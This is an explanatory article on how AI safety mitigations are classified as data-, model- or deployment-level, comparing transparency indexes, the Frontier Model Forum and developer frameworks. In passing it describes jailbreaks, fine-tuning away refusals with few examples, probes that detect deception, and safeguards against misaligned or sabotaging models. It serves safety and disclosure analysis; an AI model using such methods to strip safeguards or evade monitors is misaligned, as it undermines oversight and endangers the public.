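# Model-Level Mitigations for AI Risk: How They Differ from Data-Level and Deployment-Level Measures, and Why It Matters for Disclosure

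## Where safety measures can be added to an AI model and its products

A mitigation, or safeguard, is a measure meant to make harm from an AI model less likely or less severe. Developers of large AI models can change the data a model learns from, change the model after it has learned, or surround it with filters, monitoring and access limits once people start to use it. Writers on AI safety usually call these data-level, model-level and deployment-level mitigations. Organisations draw the lines between these categories in different places, so one document counts a measure as model-level and another does not. This matters to anyone who relies on what a developer publishes about its safeguards. The differences arise from how a developer makes a model and turns it into a product.

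### From raw text to a product

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science for governments, lists six stages in making a working product: collecting and cleaning the data, pretraining, post-training, building the model into a system, releasing it, and monitoring it afterwards. In practice the stages overlap, and sometimes different companies handle different ones. Two text models that OpenAI released in August 2025, described in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), illustrate the six stages.

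For the larger of the two models, gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI started with trillions of tokens of text (a token is a word or part of one), with an emphasis on science, programming and general knowledge. It then filtered this text to remove harmful material, especially hazardous knowledge about biology, reusing filters from an earlier model, GPT-4o.

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The model is a neural network, made of many layers of simple processing units joined by connections whose strengths are numbers called weights. The training software has the network predict what comes next in a piece of text, then adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Over trillions of tokens, the network acquires broad knowledge of language and the world. The training run for gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips, equivalent to about 240 years on a single chip. The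 result, called a base model, has not yet been trained to refuse requests. *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, notes that a base model may produce harmful text or fail to follow instructions.

Post-training is the later round of training that shapes how the base model behaves. A developer may fine-tune the model, which means training it further on chosen examples, such as good answers to imitate. The developer may also reward the model for producing answers that human raters prefer. OpenAI used post-training to teach gpt-oss-120b to reason in steps, use tools such as a web browser, and refuse requests for illicit advice and other content that OpenAI's policies forbid.

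This process produces a file of numbers, and anyone who copies the file has the model. The file for gpt-oss-120b contains 116.8 billion numbers and takes up 60.8 gibibytes, which is small enough for the model to run on one high-end processor. It doesn't include the training documents or a list of the ones that OpenAI removed.

Most people never handle a model's weights. They use a system, which is the model together with the software around it. In an example from Bengio and colleagues, GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system in which several models work behind a chat window, with web access and content processing. Such a system usually has a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions that the operator puts before every conversation. It may have classifiers, separate programs that label a user's message or the model's answer as harmful or harmless. If it has user accounts,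 the operator can also record who asked what and search the records for signs of misuse. None of these measures changes the weights, but the system prompt depends on them. It works because training has taught the model to give some instructions priority over others, and in gpt-oss-120b a system message takes priority over anything the user types.

### What a model can do and what it does when asked

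A chat model might, for example, help someone make a biological weapon. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop such weapons. It is hard to judge how far practical obstacles, such as getting hold of materials, would still stop a novice, and the same survey leaves the question open.

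A chat model could be safe for two different reasons. It might lack the knowledge or skill to help with a harmful request, which is a matter of capability (what the model can do and how well). Or it might have the knowledge but decline to share it, which is a matter of behaviour (what the model tends to do when asked). The two can look the same in a single conversation because the user gets no help either way.

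A user may get past a model's trained refusals by rewording a request until the model complies (a jailbreak). Someone who can fine-tune the model can train the refusals away. The Frontier Model Forum notes that a few dozen harmful examples are sometimes enough, because present safety training changes surface behaviour and leaves the underlying capability intact. Neither method extracts much from a model that never had the relevant knowledge, although an attacker can try to teach the model that knowledge.

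For this reason, OpenAI tested gpt-oss-120b as the public would receive it, and also tested private copies that it had fine-tuned to be dangerous in biology and cyberattacks, as an attacker might. The company's internal advisory group concluded that even these copies stayed below the capability level OpenAI calls High, at which its own rules require stronger safeguards. The company was judging its own product, but its finding about capability tells readers much more about what a determined person could do with the model file than a count of refusals, which measures behaviour.

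### Who controls which part

Who can act on each part of the chain depends on where the weights are. The developer of a served model keeps them on machines it controls. Users send text to the model through an app, or through an API, which lets other companies' software connect to it. The developer can then rewrite the system prompt overnight, tighten a classifier, close an account or withdraw the model. A company that builds a customer-service bot on someone else's model has some control too, because it can write instructions for the bot and knows its own users, but it cannot access the weights. Some developers also let customers fine-tune a served model through the API without giving them the weights.

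Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model, so the developer's control more or less ends at release. OpenAI says it published a "model card, rather than a system card" for gpt-oss because other people will build the systems and decide how to keep them safe. The company also concedes that determined attackers could fine-tune the model to get past its refusals, and that it could not then add a mitigation or revoke access. Hosting sites can take copies down, which deters casual users, but Bengio and colleagues stress that nobody can recall the copies already on private machines. Much the same would be true of a served model if someone stole its weights.

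A product built on an open-weight model can still have safeguards. A software firm that runs gpt-oss-120b can install classifiers and check its users, and OpenAI expects that some firms will have to do so if they want the protections that its own services already include. But whoever runs the model decides whether to add safeguards, and someone who runs it at home to make a weapon presumably won't.

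### Data, model, deployment

A developer can choose from at least seven measures to reduce the risk from the chat model in the example. The last column of the table gives the usual label for each.

| Measure | What the developer does | Ordinary label |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering the training data | Removes texts on dangerous biology before the model learns from them | Data |
| Unlearning | Trains the finished model further to suppress that knowledge | Model |
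| Refusal training | Teaches the model to decline requests for help with a weapon | Model |
| System prompt | Puts a standing instruction not to give such help before every conversation | Deployment |
| Output classifier | Has a second program check each answer and block dangerous ones | Deployment |
| Account monitoring | Looks for suspicious patterns in what a user asks over time | Deployment |
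| Identity checks | Opens sensitive biology functions only to people whose identity it has confirmed | Deployment |

Measures are labeled data-level, model-level, or deployment-level according to whether the developer changes the training documents, the model's weights, or the software and rules around the model. This works well enough for most measures, but data filtering is harder to classify. The developer changes the data, but users interact with the trained chat model, and any safety gain from filtering comes from the different weights that training produces.

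*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) clearly shows that filtering training data changes the model itself. The researchers trained several models from scratch, all with the same 6.9-billion-parameter architecture and the same quantity of text, and varied whether a filter had first removed documents about biology with a possible use in weapons. The filter removed 8.42 per cent of the pretraining documents. The models trained on the remainder did poorly on questions that stand in for weapons-relevant knowledge, with no visible loss in unrelated abilities. They also substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on the missing material, whereas attackers had undone earlier safeguards within several hundred steps or fewer. The questions are a harmless proxy and the models are small, so the size of the effect in a leading commercial model remains uncertain. It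 is much less uncertain that the effect is part of the model and remains when someone downloads it without the filter.

Filtering is therefore a data-level measure if measures are classified by what they act on, and a model-level measure if they are classified by where the effect ends up. Bengio and colleagues take the second approach and place data curation among the safeguards "baked into the model parameters". *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) avoids both labels and classifies measures for open-weight models mostly by timing: a developer can prevent a capability from developing during pretraining, remove it afterwards, or leave it in place and constrain access to it.

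Filtering and refusal training can both work through data, since developers commonly teach a model to refuse by training it on a dataset of refusals. They differ in that filtering removes documents before the model learns from them, while refusal training adds examples after the knowledge is in the weights.

O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use dangerous information when it was in the prompt, as it would be if a search tool had retrieved it. A chat model whose weights hold little about a pathogen may therefore become more useful to an attacker when its operator connects it to the web, even though its training data and weights haven't changed. Testing the model without web access would not reveal this added risk.

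### What a claim of safety covers

Published test results often combine these parts. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the technical report on an open-weight model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, is more careful than most. It distinguishes the model's intrinsic safety from the external risk control system that DeepSeek runs in its official service, and aims to report results with and without that system. Only the results without it apply to someone who has downloaded the weights. The results for other companies' models, however, reflect both the model's own safety and whatever controls the company has put around it, so they are not directly comparable with the results for DeepSeek's model alone.

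*o3-mini vs DeepSeek-R1* (2025) found that DeepSeek-R1 produced ten times as many unsafe responses as o3-mini, a model that OpenAI served at the time. But a safeguard rejected 44.8 per cent of the test inputs, apparently before they reached o3-mini. The service therefore seems to explain part of o3-mini's low count, and the tests don't show how the model would have answered the rejected inputs. When a developer says that its model is safe, the claim could be about the training data, the weights, or the service that stood in front of them during the test.

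## How indexes and expert reports define a model-level mitigation

A developer describing its own safeguards can use whatever categories suit its product. Researchers who compare many developers need one set of categories for all of them, and they have to decide in advance which disclosures are about the model and which are about something else. The team behind Stanford University's Foundation Model Transparency Index has made this decision twice and reached different answers. (A foundation model is a large model that people can adapt to many uses, like the ones behind chat services.)

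The index measures openness. It consists of 100 yes-or-no questions, called indicators, and a company earns a point for each one it answers in enough detail in its disclosures. A company with a high score reveals a lot but could still have poor safeguards. Under the 2023 rules, a company could earn a point for model mitigations by reporting that it did nothing to reduce risk.

### The 2023 definitions

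*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) arranges its indicators along the supply chain. Of these, 32 cover upstream resources such as data and computing power, 33 cover the model itself, and 35 cover its downstream distribution and use. Two groups of indicators have "mitigations" in their names, Data Mitigations in the upstream part and Model Mitigations in the part on the model.

Data Mitigations contains only two indicators, and neither covers dangerous knowledge. For one, a developer must disclose any steps it takes "to mitigate the presence of PII in the data" (PII is personally identifiable information, such as names and phone numbers). The other has nearly the same wording for copyrighted information.

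The scoring notes widen the group beyond measures applied to data. One example they give of a step that would count for privacy is "reducing the likelihood that models will output personal information". A developer could do that without changing the data, by training the finished model to withhold phone numbers, or perhaps by blocking them with an output filter. So although Data Mitigations covers only two kinds of harm, it includes measures against them that most people would call model-level or deployment-level.

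The notes also appear to contain an error. A developer earns the privacy point if it reports that it takes no steps, in line with a general policy of rewarding honest answers. The matching sentence on copyright omits the word "not", so a developer earns that point by reporting that it does take steps. *The 2023 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of the same work, keeps the sentence unchanged.

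Bommasani and colleagues place their indicator for "Harmful data filtration" in the Data group, along with the size and sources of the training set, rather than in either mitigation group. A developer gets the point for describing its filter or for reporting that it has none. The notes give violence and child sexual abuse material as examples of harmful content, and texts useful for making weapons would presumably count too. Under these rules, the filter OpenAI used to remove texts on dangerous biology from gpt-oss-120b's training data would have earned credit as a fact about the data, but not as a safeguard.

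The Model Mitigations group covers interventions "implemented by the developer at the level of the model" that "reduce the likelihood and/or the severity of the model's risks". Only the phrase "at the level of the model" separates these from other mitigations, and the notes give no example of an intervention that would or wouldn't qualify. They add only that developers may use other terms or think of mitigations differently. Refusal training surely qualifies. An output classifier is a less clear case because, although the developer supplies it and it reduces the model's risks, it is a separate program.

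A developer can earn up to five points in this group. It gets one for describing several mitigations, even incompletely, and one for demonstrating them in a form that people without technical training can follow. It gets a third for measuring the effect of the mitigations and reporting the results, and a fourth if outsiders could repeat the measurement. It gets the fifth if independent parties can evaluate the mitigations, even if nobody has done so. The rules are stricter for capabilities and risks, where a third party must have carried out an evaluation and made the results public.

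According to one of the notes, outsiders who want to repeat an evaluation of a mitigation will usually need details of a comparison with a baseline, which may be a "different, unmitigated version of the model". For refusal training, the developer already has that version, because it is the model as it stood before the training. For a data filter, the developer would have to train a second model from scratch on the unfiltered text. O'Brien and colleagues did this with small models, but it would cost far more for a model the size of gpt-oss-120b. For an output classifier, the baseline is the same model with the classifier switched off. The note fits post-training best, which suggests that the team had post-training in mind. The team later adopted that term.

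Some changes to the model could also earn points outside the Model Mitigations group. A developer can get a point in the downstream part for explaining how it enforces its policy on what the model may and may not produce, and one example in the notes is updating the model in response to problems. If OpenAI had retrained a deployed model to refuse a type of biology question that it used to answer, a description of that retraining could have counted under policy enforcement, Model Mitigations, or both.

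### What changed in 2025

The 2024 edition of the index kept the original 100 indicators. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) has 55 new indicators, 36 adapted from old ones and nine unchanged. The team revised them partly because it had been giving points for disclosures too vague to be useful, and because it had found that developers characterise capabilities, risks and mitigations in different ways. The index now asks each developer to list its own mitigations and state which risk each one addresses.

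| 2023: Model Mitigations | 2025: Model Mitigations |
|---|---|
| Does the developer describe its model mitigations? | Does it disclose the post-training mitigations that it used in developing the model? |
| Does it demonstrate them to a general audience? | Does it disclose how these mitigations correspond to its list of risks? |
| Does it evaluate them rigorously and report the results? | Does it evaluate and disclose the impact of post-training mitigations? |
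| Could outsiders reproduce the evaluations? | Does it publish code and prompts that let outsiders reproduce them? |
| Can third parties evaluate the mitigations? | No counterpart in this group |
| No counterpart | Does it disclose its security measures against theft or unauthorised release of the weights? |

The important change is from "model" to "post-training", which makes the definition narrower and much clearer, since a developer knows which measures it applied after pretraining. In their discussion of the results, Wan and colleagues still write "model-level mitigations" when they report on an indicator that covers only post-training ones. They seem to treat the two terms as synonyms. A reader who takes "model-level" to mean anything that changes the weights could easily conclude that the finding also covers data filtering.

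The team merged the Data Mitigations group with some indicators from the old Data group to form Data Processing, where a developer has to disclose the methods it uses to turn acquired data into training data, the main purpose of each method, and how it carries each one out. A developer that filters out dangerous biology can therefore earn more credit for a full account of the filter than it could in 2023, when a description earned a single point.

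But the three Data Processing indicators don't cover whether a method works. The effectiveness indicator is in the Model Mitigations group, and its definition mentions only post-training. A developer that trained one model on filtered text and another on unfiltered text, then compared the models' knowledge, would have very good evidence of whether its filter reduces risk. As the definitions are worded, it would get no mitigation point for publishing that evidence, although it could probably use the results in an evaluation of the model's risks. It would get the point if it measured the effect of its refusal training instead.

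The indicator on theft doesn't fit with the other four. Wan and colleagues describe Model Mitigations as being about post-training mitigations and their evaluation, but encryption and limits on staff access don't change the weights. The team added the indicator following recent cybersecurity guidance, and the model part of the index is a natural place for a question about the model file. Within this one group of indicators, "model mitigation" can therefore mean either a change to the weights after pretraining or protection of the weights from people who want to copy them.

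Measures around the model got their own group for the first time, called Downstream Mitigations. Its three new indicators cover the defences in a developer's own products, the defences it builds in or recommends for other companies that use its model, and any special mitigations for business customers. The group also took in older indicators on detecting machine-generated content and on documentation for responsible use. An output classifier now seems to belong in this group, although the definition for a developer's own products refers only to mitigations "against adversarial attacks". That phrase plainly covers jailbreaks, but it is less clear that it covers someone who simply asks for help with a weapon.

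The 2025 index also lists other deployment measures under headings that don't mention mitigations. A company earns a point under Model Behavior Policy for publishing the default system prompt, and one under Acceptable Use Policy for explaining how it enforces its rules on users. The team has also moved some release material, such as the stages of a launch and the terms of use, from the downstream part of the index to the model part, so an indicator's place in the model part doesn't show that it concerns the weights.

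### Sorting by what a measure does

The Frontier Model Forum published its report on mitigations in June 2025, some months before the new index. The Forum's members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, so the report largely describes what those companies do or are researching. It covers only severe risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, advanced cyberattacks, and AI systems that could act dangerously on their own. The report sorts what it calls "model- and system-level mitigations" into five types by purpose, not by level.

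Capability limitation keeps dangerous knowledge or skills out of the model. Behavioural alignment shapes how the model responds to requests and how it acts when nobody is directing it. Detection and intervention uses automated checks to notice harmful use, after which the operator can block an answer, end the session or pass the case to a human reviewer. Access control determines who can use the model, which of its capabilities they can use, and what the model itself can access, such as files and outside networks. The Forum's supporting ecosystem category covers help that developers give to other people's defences, such as backing better screening of synthetic DNA orders.

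The Frontier Model Forum classes data filtering as capability limitation, alongside unlearning, whereas Wan and colleagues would put the two in different parts of their index. The Forum says that capability limitation methods "alter the model's weights or training process", which is broad enough to include a measure that the developer applies before the model exists. The type also includes distillation, which here means deriving a specialised model from a more general one. The specialised model might, for example, be good at medical diagnosis but lack the knowledge needed for biological weapons.

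Some measures fit more than one of the five types. For example, some developers let customers fine-tune a served model, and a customer could use this to remove the model's refusals. The Forum suggests that the developer could screen customers, run a classifier over their training data, and compare the model's safety before and after fine-tuning. It lists all three measures under behavioural alignment, presumably because they aim to preserve the model's good behaviour. But screening customers also controls access, and the Forum includes fine-tuning data among the things that detection systems can examine.

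Probes are also hard to classify. A probe is a very simple classifier that reads a model's activations, the intermediate results of its calculations as it processes a request. Developers can train a probe to recognise patterns that go with harmful content or deception, sometimes when the visible text looks harmless. The Forum puts probes under detection, next to programs that read only the text. A probe doesn't change the weights, and a person who copies the weights doesn't get the probe unless the developer supplies it separately. Someone who takes "model-level" to mean "inside the model" might well disagree with the Forum's classification. A probe is fitted so closely to one model that the developer generally has to retrain it for each new version.

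The Frontier Model Forum's report excludes organisational security, risk governance and safety culture. Protecting weights from theft is therefore not one of its five types of mitigation, although Stanford's 2025 index counts it as a model mitigation.

### Two wider surveys

Bengio and colleagues sort safeguards mostly by when they are applied. Their November 2025 update to the International AI Safety Report divided technical safeguards into three stages: training, deployment and after deployment. Filtering, unlearning and refusal training all belong to the training stage. The 2026 report lists six stages and separates data work from training, but its discussion of safeguards groups data curation with changes to the model.

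How a report classifies filtering depends on how many stages it divides development into. If training is a single stage, a developer's data filter and its refusal training fall in the same category, and nearly everything in that category affects the weights. If data work is a separate stage, the same filter falls in a different category from refusal training. Two reports can therefore both classify by stage and still disagree about whether filtering belongs with changes to the model.

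Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology took a much wider view in a taxonomy drawn from 831 mitigations. Its four headings are governance and oversight, technical and security controls, operational processes, and transparency and accountability. The taxonomy doesn't separate data, model and deployment measures, and much of it concerns people and procedures, such as setting up a review board, that would be hard to classify that way. Teaching a model to refuse and filtering its answers are both technical controls, so a reader can't tell from the heading alone whether a safeguard would remain in a downloaded copy of the weights.

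### Three ways of classifying

These schemes classify measures by different criteria: when the developer applies them, whether their effects stay with the weights, and what they are supposed to do.

Classification by stage is the easiest to apply. A developer knows when it filtered its data and when it trained its model to refuse, and it can document each step separately. An outsider who wants details of a filter can ask for the data processing records without having to determine how the filter affected the finished model. This helps when compiling an index that scores 13 companies on what they disclose.

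Sorting mitigations by stage is difficult when models keep changing after release. Suppose a developer discovers, six months after release, that a certain phrasing gets its chat model to explain how to grow a pathogen, and fine-tunes the model to refuse. The developer has used a post-training method well after deployment. The 2025 index covers post-training mitigations that a developer implements "when developing the model", and it is unclear whether that includes fixes to a deployed model. Sorting by stage also groups unlearning with refusal training, because both come after pretraining, which hides the difference between removing knowledge from a model and training the model not to reveal it.

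Classifying mitigations by persistence is most useful when someone other than the developer has the weights, whether through release or theft. At that point, it matters how the model behaves without external safeguards, regardless of when the developer applied the mitigation. Testers can observe this behavior by running the model without those safeguards.

Sorting mitigations by whether they persist in the model file works poorly for measures against theft. These measures don't change the file, so the test groups them with output classifiers and account checks, which a thief would leave behind. But their purpose is to stop the thief from getting the file. Output classifiers depend on that protection, since anyone who steals the weights can run the model without a classifier.

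Persistence is also a matter of degree. Refusal training and data filtering both survive copying, but attackers can often undo refusal training much more easily than the filtering that O'Brien and colleagues tested. Calling both persistent is therefore accurate but not very informative. A developer that claims persistence should say whether the safeguard only survives copying or also survives an attempt to remove it.

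Classifying mitigations by function is useful when starting from a specific threat. If the threat is a novice seeking help with a biological weapon, the Forum's types correspond to different points at which the attempt could fail: the model might lack the knowledge, the model might refuse, a classifier might catch the answer, or the novice might never get access. A team that had worked only on refusal training would easily see that one successful jailbreak would leave no other barrier. That gap would be less obvious if measures were classified by when they are applied or by whether they are in the weights.

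The weakness of classifying measures by function is that the function is often only what the developer intended. Developers use unlearning to remove knowledge, and the Frontier Model Forum labels it accordingly, but the Forum also warns that fine-tuning on a small dataset may restore the knowledge, or that the model may infer it again from related information. If the knowledge comes back that easily, the developer may only have suppressed it, much as refusal training does. Determining which label is right requires testing the model.

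Some arrangements also combine functions. The Forum describes a developer that gives verified medical researchers a model with fewer restrictions on discussing pathogens, for vaccine work. The identity check is access control, but researchers who pass it get a model that behaves differently, perhaps with different weights. Anyone evaluating the developer's safeguards would need to know which version they were testing.

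### The seven measures side by side

The table applies these schemes to the chat model that might help someone make a biological weapon. An asterisk marks a placement that follows from an indicator's wording, although the index doesn't mention the measure by name. "Undecided" means the source has no clear place for the measure, or has more than one.

| Measure | 2023 index | 2025 index | Function, after the Frontier Model Forum | Stage | Stays with copied weights? |
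|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering the training data | Data | Data Processing* | Capability limitation | Before pretraining | Yes |
| Unlearning | Model Mitigations* | Model Mitigations* | Capability limitation | After pretraining | Yes |
| Refusal training | Model Mitigations* | Model Mitigations* | Behavioural alignment | After pretraining | Yes |
| System prompt | Undecided | Model Behavior Policy | Undecided | Deployment | No |
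| Output classifier | Undecided | Downstream Mitigations* | Detection and intervention | Deployment | No |
| Account monitoring | Usage Policy* | Acceptable Use Policy* | Undecided | Deployment | No |
| Identity checks | Usage Policy* | Undecided | Access control | Deployment | No |

The schemes all classify unlearning and refusal training as changes to the model. They differ on data filtering, because both editions of the index classify it as data-level even though its effect remains in the model's weights.

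Some of the undecided cells are minor. The Forum lists past user interactions among the things a detection system can examine, but it also discusses monitoring for suspicious activity under access control, so account monitoring could fall under either type. In the 2025 index, a developer could describe its identity checks under the indicator on who may use the model or under the specialised access indicator, which is in the model part.

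The system prompt is harder to classify because its text is stored outside the weights, while the training that makes a model prioritise system-level instructions changes the weights themselves. The Frontier Model Forum classifies that training as behavioural alignment. Someone who copies the weights of such a model doesn't get the developer's standing instruction not to help with weapons, and can write a replacement that the model has been trained to prioritise.

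## How AI developers classify their own safeguards

Developers usually classify their own safeguards to answer a narrower question than Stanford's researchers asked, such as whether one model is safe enough to release. Their categories often combine changes to the model with changes to the software around it. Google DeepMind, for example, counts training a model to refuse requests as a deployment measure.

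### Frameworks and cards

Developers describe their safeguards mainly in safety frameworks and in model or system cards. A safety framework is a standing policy in which a developer names the capabilities that would make a model dangerous, such as giving a novice real help with a biological weapon, and says what it will do when a model gets close to them. A model or system card accompanies a particular model and describes what the developer tested and found.

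AI developers call their safety documents either model cards or system cards. Read literally, a model card describes the weights, and a system card describes the product, including its filters, instructions and tools. OpenAI relied on this distinction when it named its gpt-oss card. Others use the terms more loosely. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) uses the phrase "this model card" in its second paragraph. Fortune (2025) reported that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a safety report, and used both terms for the missing document.

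The documents' contents don't match their names either. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page describes the cards as overviews of how the company designed and evaluated a model, yet the card for Gemini 3 Pro also lists safety filters that belong to Google's products. Anthropic calls its release documents system cards, but it says in its *Risk Report* (2026) that those cards mostly assess what its models can do, and that the report will discuss security controls and deployment safeguards more fully. Anthropic expects to publish a risk report every three to six months, covering all its models, including those it runs only internally. For readers who want to know about the filters around Claude, Anthropic's model, the risk report is probably a better starting point than the system card.

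Some cards fall between describing a model and describing a deployed system. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) states that it focuses on the Grok 4 model, but it reports evaluations of two versions, one used in xAI's consumer apps and one in its business API. If those versions have different instructions or filters, the results describe two systems built on one model. A card's title is therefore weak evidence of what the developer tested, and readers have to check which version the results cover and which safeguards were on.

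### Google DeepMind's two categories

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, 2026) has only two categories of mitigation. Security mitigations protect the weights from people who would copy or alter them without permission. Deployment mitigations counter "the misuse or misaligned expression of critical capabilities in deployments". Misuse means a person using the model to do harm, and misaligned expression means the model acting in ways its developer did not intend.

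The company's examples of deployment mitigations are safety post-training, account moderation, finding and patching jailbreaks, checking users' identities, paying outsiders who report flaws, and monitoring inputs, outputs and the model's written reasoning. Safety post-training changes the model's weights, and patching a jailbreak might too if the patch involves retraining. The other measures do not change the weights.

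Google DeepMind has used this arrangement, with the same two categories, since its *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* of May 2024. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) summarises the lowest level of deployment control in that version as safety fine-tuning and filters. Version 2.0, from February 2025, again lists safety fine-tuning among the deployment mitigations, along with filtering for misuse.

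Stanford's 2025 index covers post-training safeguards under Model Mitigations. Google could therefore earn credit in the index for a model mitigation by describing a round of refusal training, and report the same training as a deployment mitigation under its own policy. Both labels would be correct under their respective definitions.

Google DeepMind doesn't explain why it classifies refusal training as a deployment mitigation, but the choice makes sense given how an attacker could get dangerous knowledge from a Gemini model. The attacker can question the model that Google serves or obtain its weights. Refusal training helps mainly against the first approach, and security mitigations block the second. Google DeepMind warns that releasing or altering the weights may let people remove safeguards "trained into or deployed with the model". This wording distinguishes two kinds of safeguard, but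 the distinction doesn't affect the policy because an attacker with the weights can remove both.

The label also affects when the company has to act. Google DeepMind requires its deployment mitigations to reduce misuse risks to an acceptable level before it releases a model outside Google. It doesn't require this for internal use or further development, where it relies on background checks and access restrictions to guard against insiders. The company could therefore run a model with dangerous knowledge of biology and no refusal training inside Google without breaking its misuse rules, provided it judged the weights secure enough.

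For models that could greatly speed up AI research or undermine human control, the company also requires deployment mitigations for high-risk internal uses, such as building its own security infrastructure. Its examples of these mitigations include alignment training, which is intended to make the model behave as its developer wants. The company's use of "deployment" therefore covers changes to the weights of a model that only its own staff have used.

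Google DeepMind does not name data filtering in the framework's lists of example mitigations. The framework mentions training data under security, as something staff may check for signs of tampering. The lists are only illustrative, so the omission doesn't show that the company has no filter for dangerous texts. The way the framework works may explain the omission. The company first assesses whether a model has reached a critical capability level, the point at which it could contribute to severe harm if nobody applied mitigations. If a data filter kept the relevant biology out of the weights, the model would score poorly on the tests and might never reach the level that triggers the framework's main mitigation process. The filter's effect would then appear in the assessment only as a low biology score.

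Refusal training is harder to overlook in a capability assessment than data filtering, because testers measuring capability will try to get past the refusals. A framework built on capability thresholds therefore tends to treat refusal training as a mitigation and data filtering as part of how the model was made. This is an inference from the framework's procedure, and it would apply to any developer that tests for dangerous capability before adding safeguards.

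### Other categories at the same company

Google uses different categories in its other documents. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) divides mitigations into pre-training, post-training and product-level measures. These include dataset filtering, supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human and critic feedback, and safety filtering in the product. Refusal training would be a post-training measure in this scheme, and data filtering does count as a mitigation.

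A separate passage in the card describes how Google processed the training data. The harmful content it names is pornography, violence and material that breaks the laws on child sexual abuse. Google may well have removed texts on dangerous pathogens too, but the passage doesn't mention them. A reader who saw "dataset filtering" in the list of mitigations could easily assume, without support from the card, that it covered those texts.

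Google's (2026) update on its responsible AI work comes closest to a plain split between model and system. It describes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, then adds "out-of-model mitigations" such as safety filters and conditional system instructions, which clearly places the system prompt outside the model. Google Cloud's *Safety (Responsible AI)*, a guide for business customers, similarly separates the safety designed into Gemini from an "independent protection layer" that blocks child sexual abuse material and copyrighted text. Customers can't configure the filters in that layer.

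Google sometimes doesn't categorize its safeguards. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026), a model card from August, describes how experts tested whether the model could help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Some of the experts got accurate and usable information for every step of both scenarios they tried. Google DeepMind concluded that the model had reached an alert threshold, a warning point set a little below the critical level. It concluded that the model had not reached the critical level, partly because the experts had to steer it to get certain details.

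Google adds that it is shipping the model with "updated safeguards" against this kind of misuse. It doesn't specify in the model card whether these are new training, new filters or both, although it publishes a longer safety report on the model separately. The difference would matter to anyone using an older Gemini model, because Google could put a new filter in front of several models at once, whereas new refusal training protects only the model that received it.

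### Anthropic's levels of protection

Anthropic organizes its *Risk Report* by threat, with separate sections on sabotage by AI models, automated research, known chemical and biological weapons, and novel ones. The section on known weapons divides Anthropic's safeguards by AI Safety Level (ASL), a set of tiers in which more capable models get stronger protection.

The ASL-2 protections include harmlessness training, which teaches a model to avoid giving harmful answers, and channels for reporting vulnerabilities. The more extensive ASL-3 protections include classifiers that check conversations in real time, monitoring after the fact, access controls, payments for reported flaws, threat intelligence, rapid response, and security for the model weights. In February 2026, Claude Sonnet 4 was the most capable model with only ASL-2 protections, while the stronger Claude Opus 4.6 had ASL-3 protections.

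The tiers rank safeguards by how much protection a model needs, but they also come close to separating model-level measures from system-level ones, though they weren't designed to. Harmlessness training, which changes the model's weights, is in the lower tier, and the measures that distinguish the upper tier operate outside the model. Anthropic describes ASL-3 as an enhanced set of protections, so the upper tier presumably adds to the lower one instead of replacing it, and Opus 4.6 would have harmlessness training as well.

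In a 2025 description of its ASL-3 safeguards, Anthropic writes that some users, whom it vets manually, may use models whose output its classifiers don't restrict. For a biologist with such an exemption, the model's trained refusals would be among the few remaining barriers inside the conversation, so this supposedly basic measure could matter most for the people with the widest access. The strength of those refusals can also differ between versions of the same model. For example, Anthropic separately assesses a variant of Claude Opus 4.6 with reduced refusals.

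Anthropic classifies training differently in its section on sabotage, where the feared harm comes from the model rather than a user. It discusses the incentives that training gave the model, and the resulting behaviour, as part of the model's current state. Under mitigations it lists monitoring, security controls and audits for dangerous goals. This suggests that Anthropic treats training as a safeguard against malicious users, but as part of the evidence about whether the model itself is dangerous. Google DeepMind lists alignment training among its deployment mitigations for much the same threat.

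### OpenAI's adversaries

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* lists example safeguards in an appendix, divided into three groups: safeguards against malicious users, safeguards against a misaligned model, and security controls. Like the Frontier Model Forum's scheme, it classifies safeguards by function, but it starts from who or what might cause the harm. Refusal training for biology and output classifiers would presumably go in the group on malicious users. Training that makes a model follow its developer's intentions would go in the group on misaligned models. One round of post-training could do both jobs and so appear in both groups.

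*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the current version, identifies the safeguards each capability requires. A model with High capability in biology always needs security controls, and it also needs safeguards against misuse if OpenAI deploys it externally. Google DeepMind's policy has much the same structure under different headings.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, an earlier version, gave each model one risk score before mitigation and another after it. OpenAI could deploy a model with a post-mitigation score of medium or below, and could continue developing one that scored high or below. It based its security against weight theft on the pre-mitigation score, which is closer to the risk from a stolen copy. The post-mitigation score didn't distinguish between the effects of refusals and filters, so a developer could get the same score with strong refusals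 and weak filters, or the reverse.

In May 2026, OpenAI published a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), to explain how its practices fit California law and the European Union's code for general-purpose AI. The Preparedness Framework remains the foundation. The new framework has separate parts for safety mitigations, security risk management and model reporting. Its main headings don't include the split between malicious users and misaligned models that organises the Preparedness Framework's appendix.

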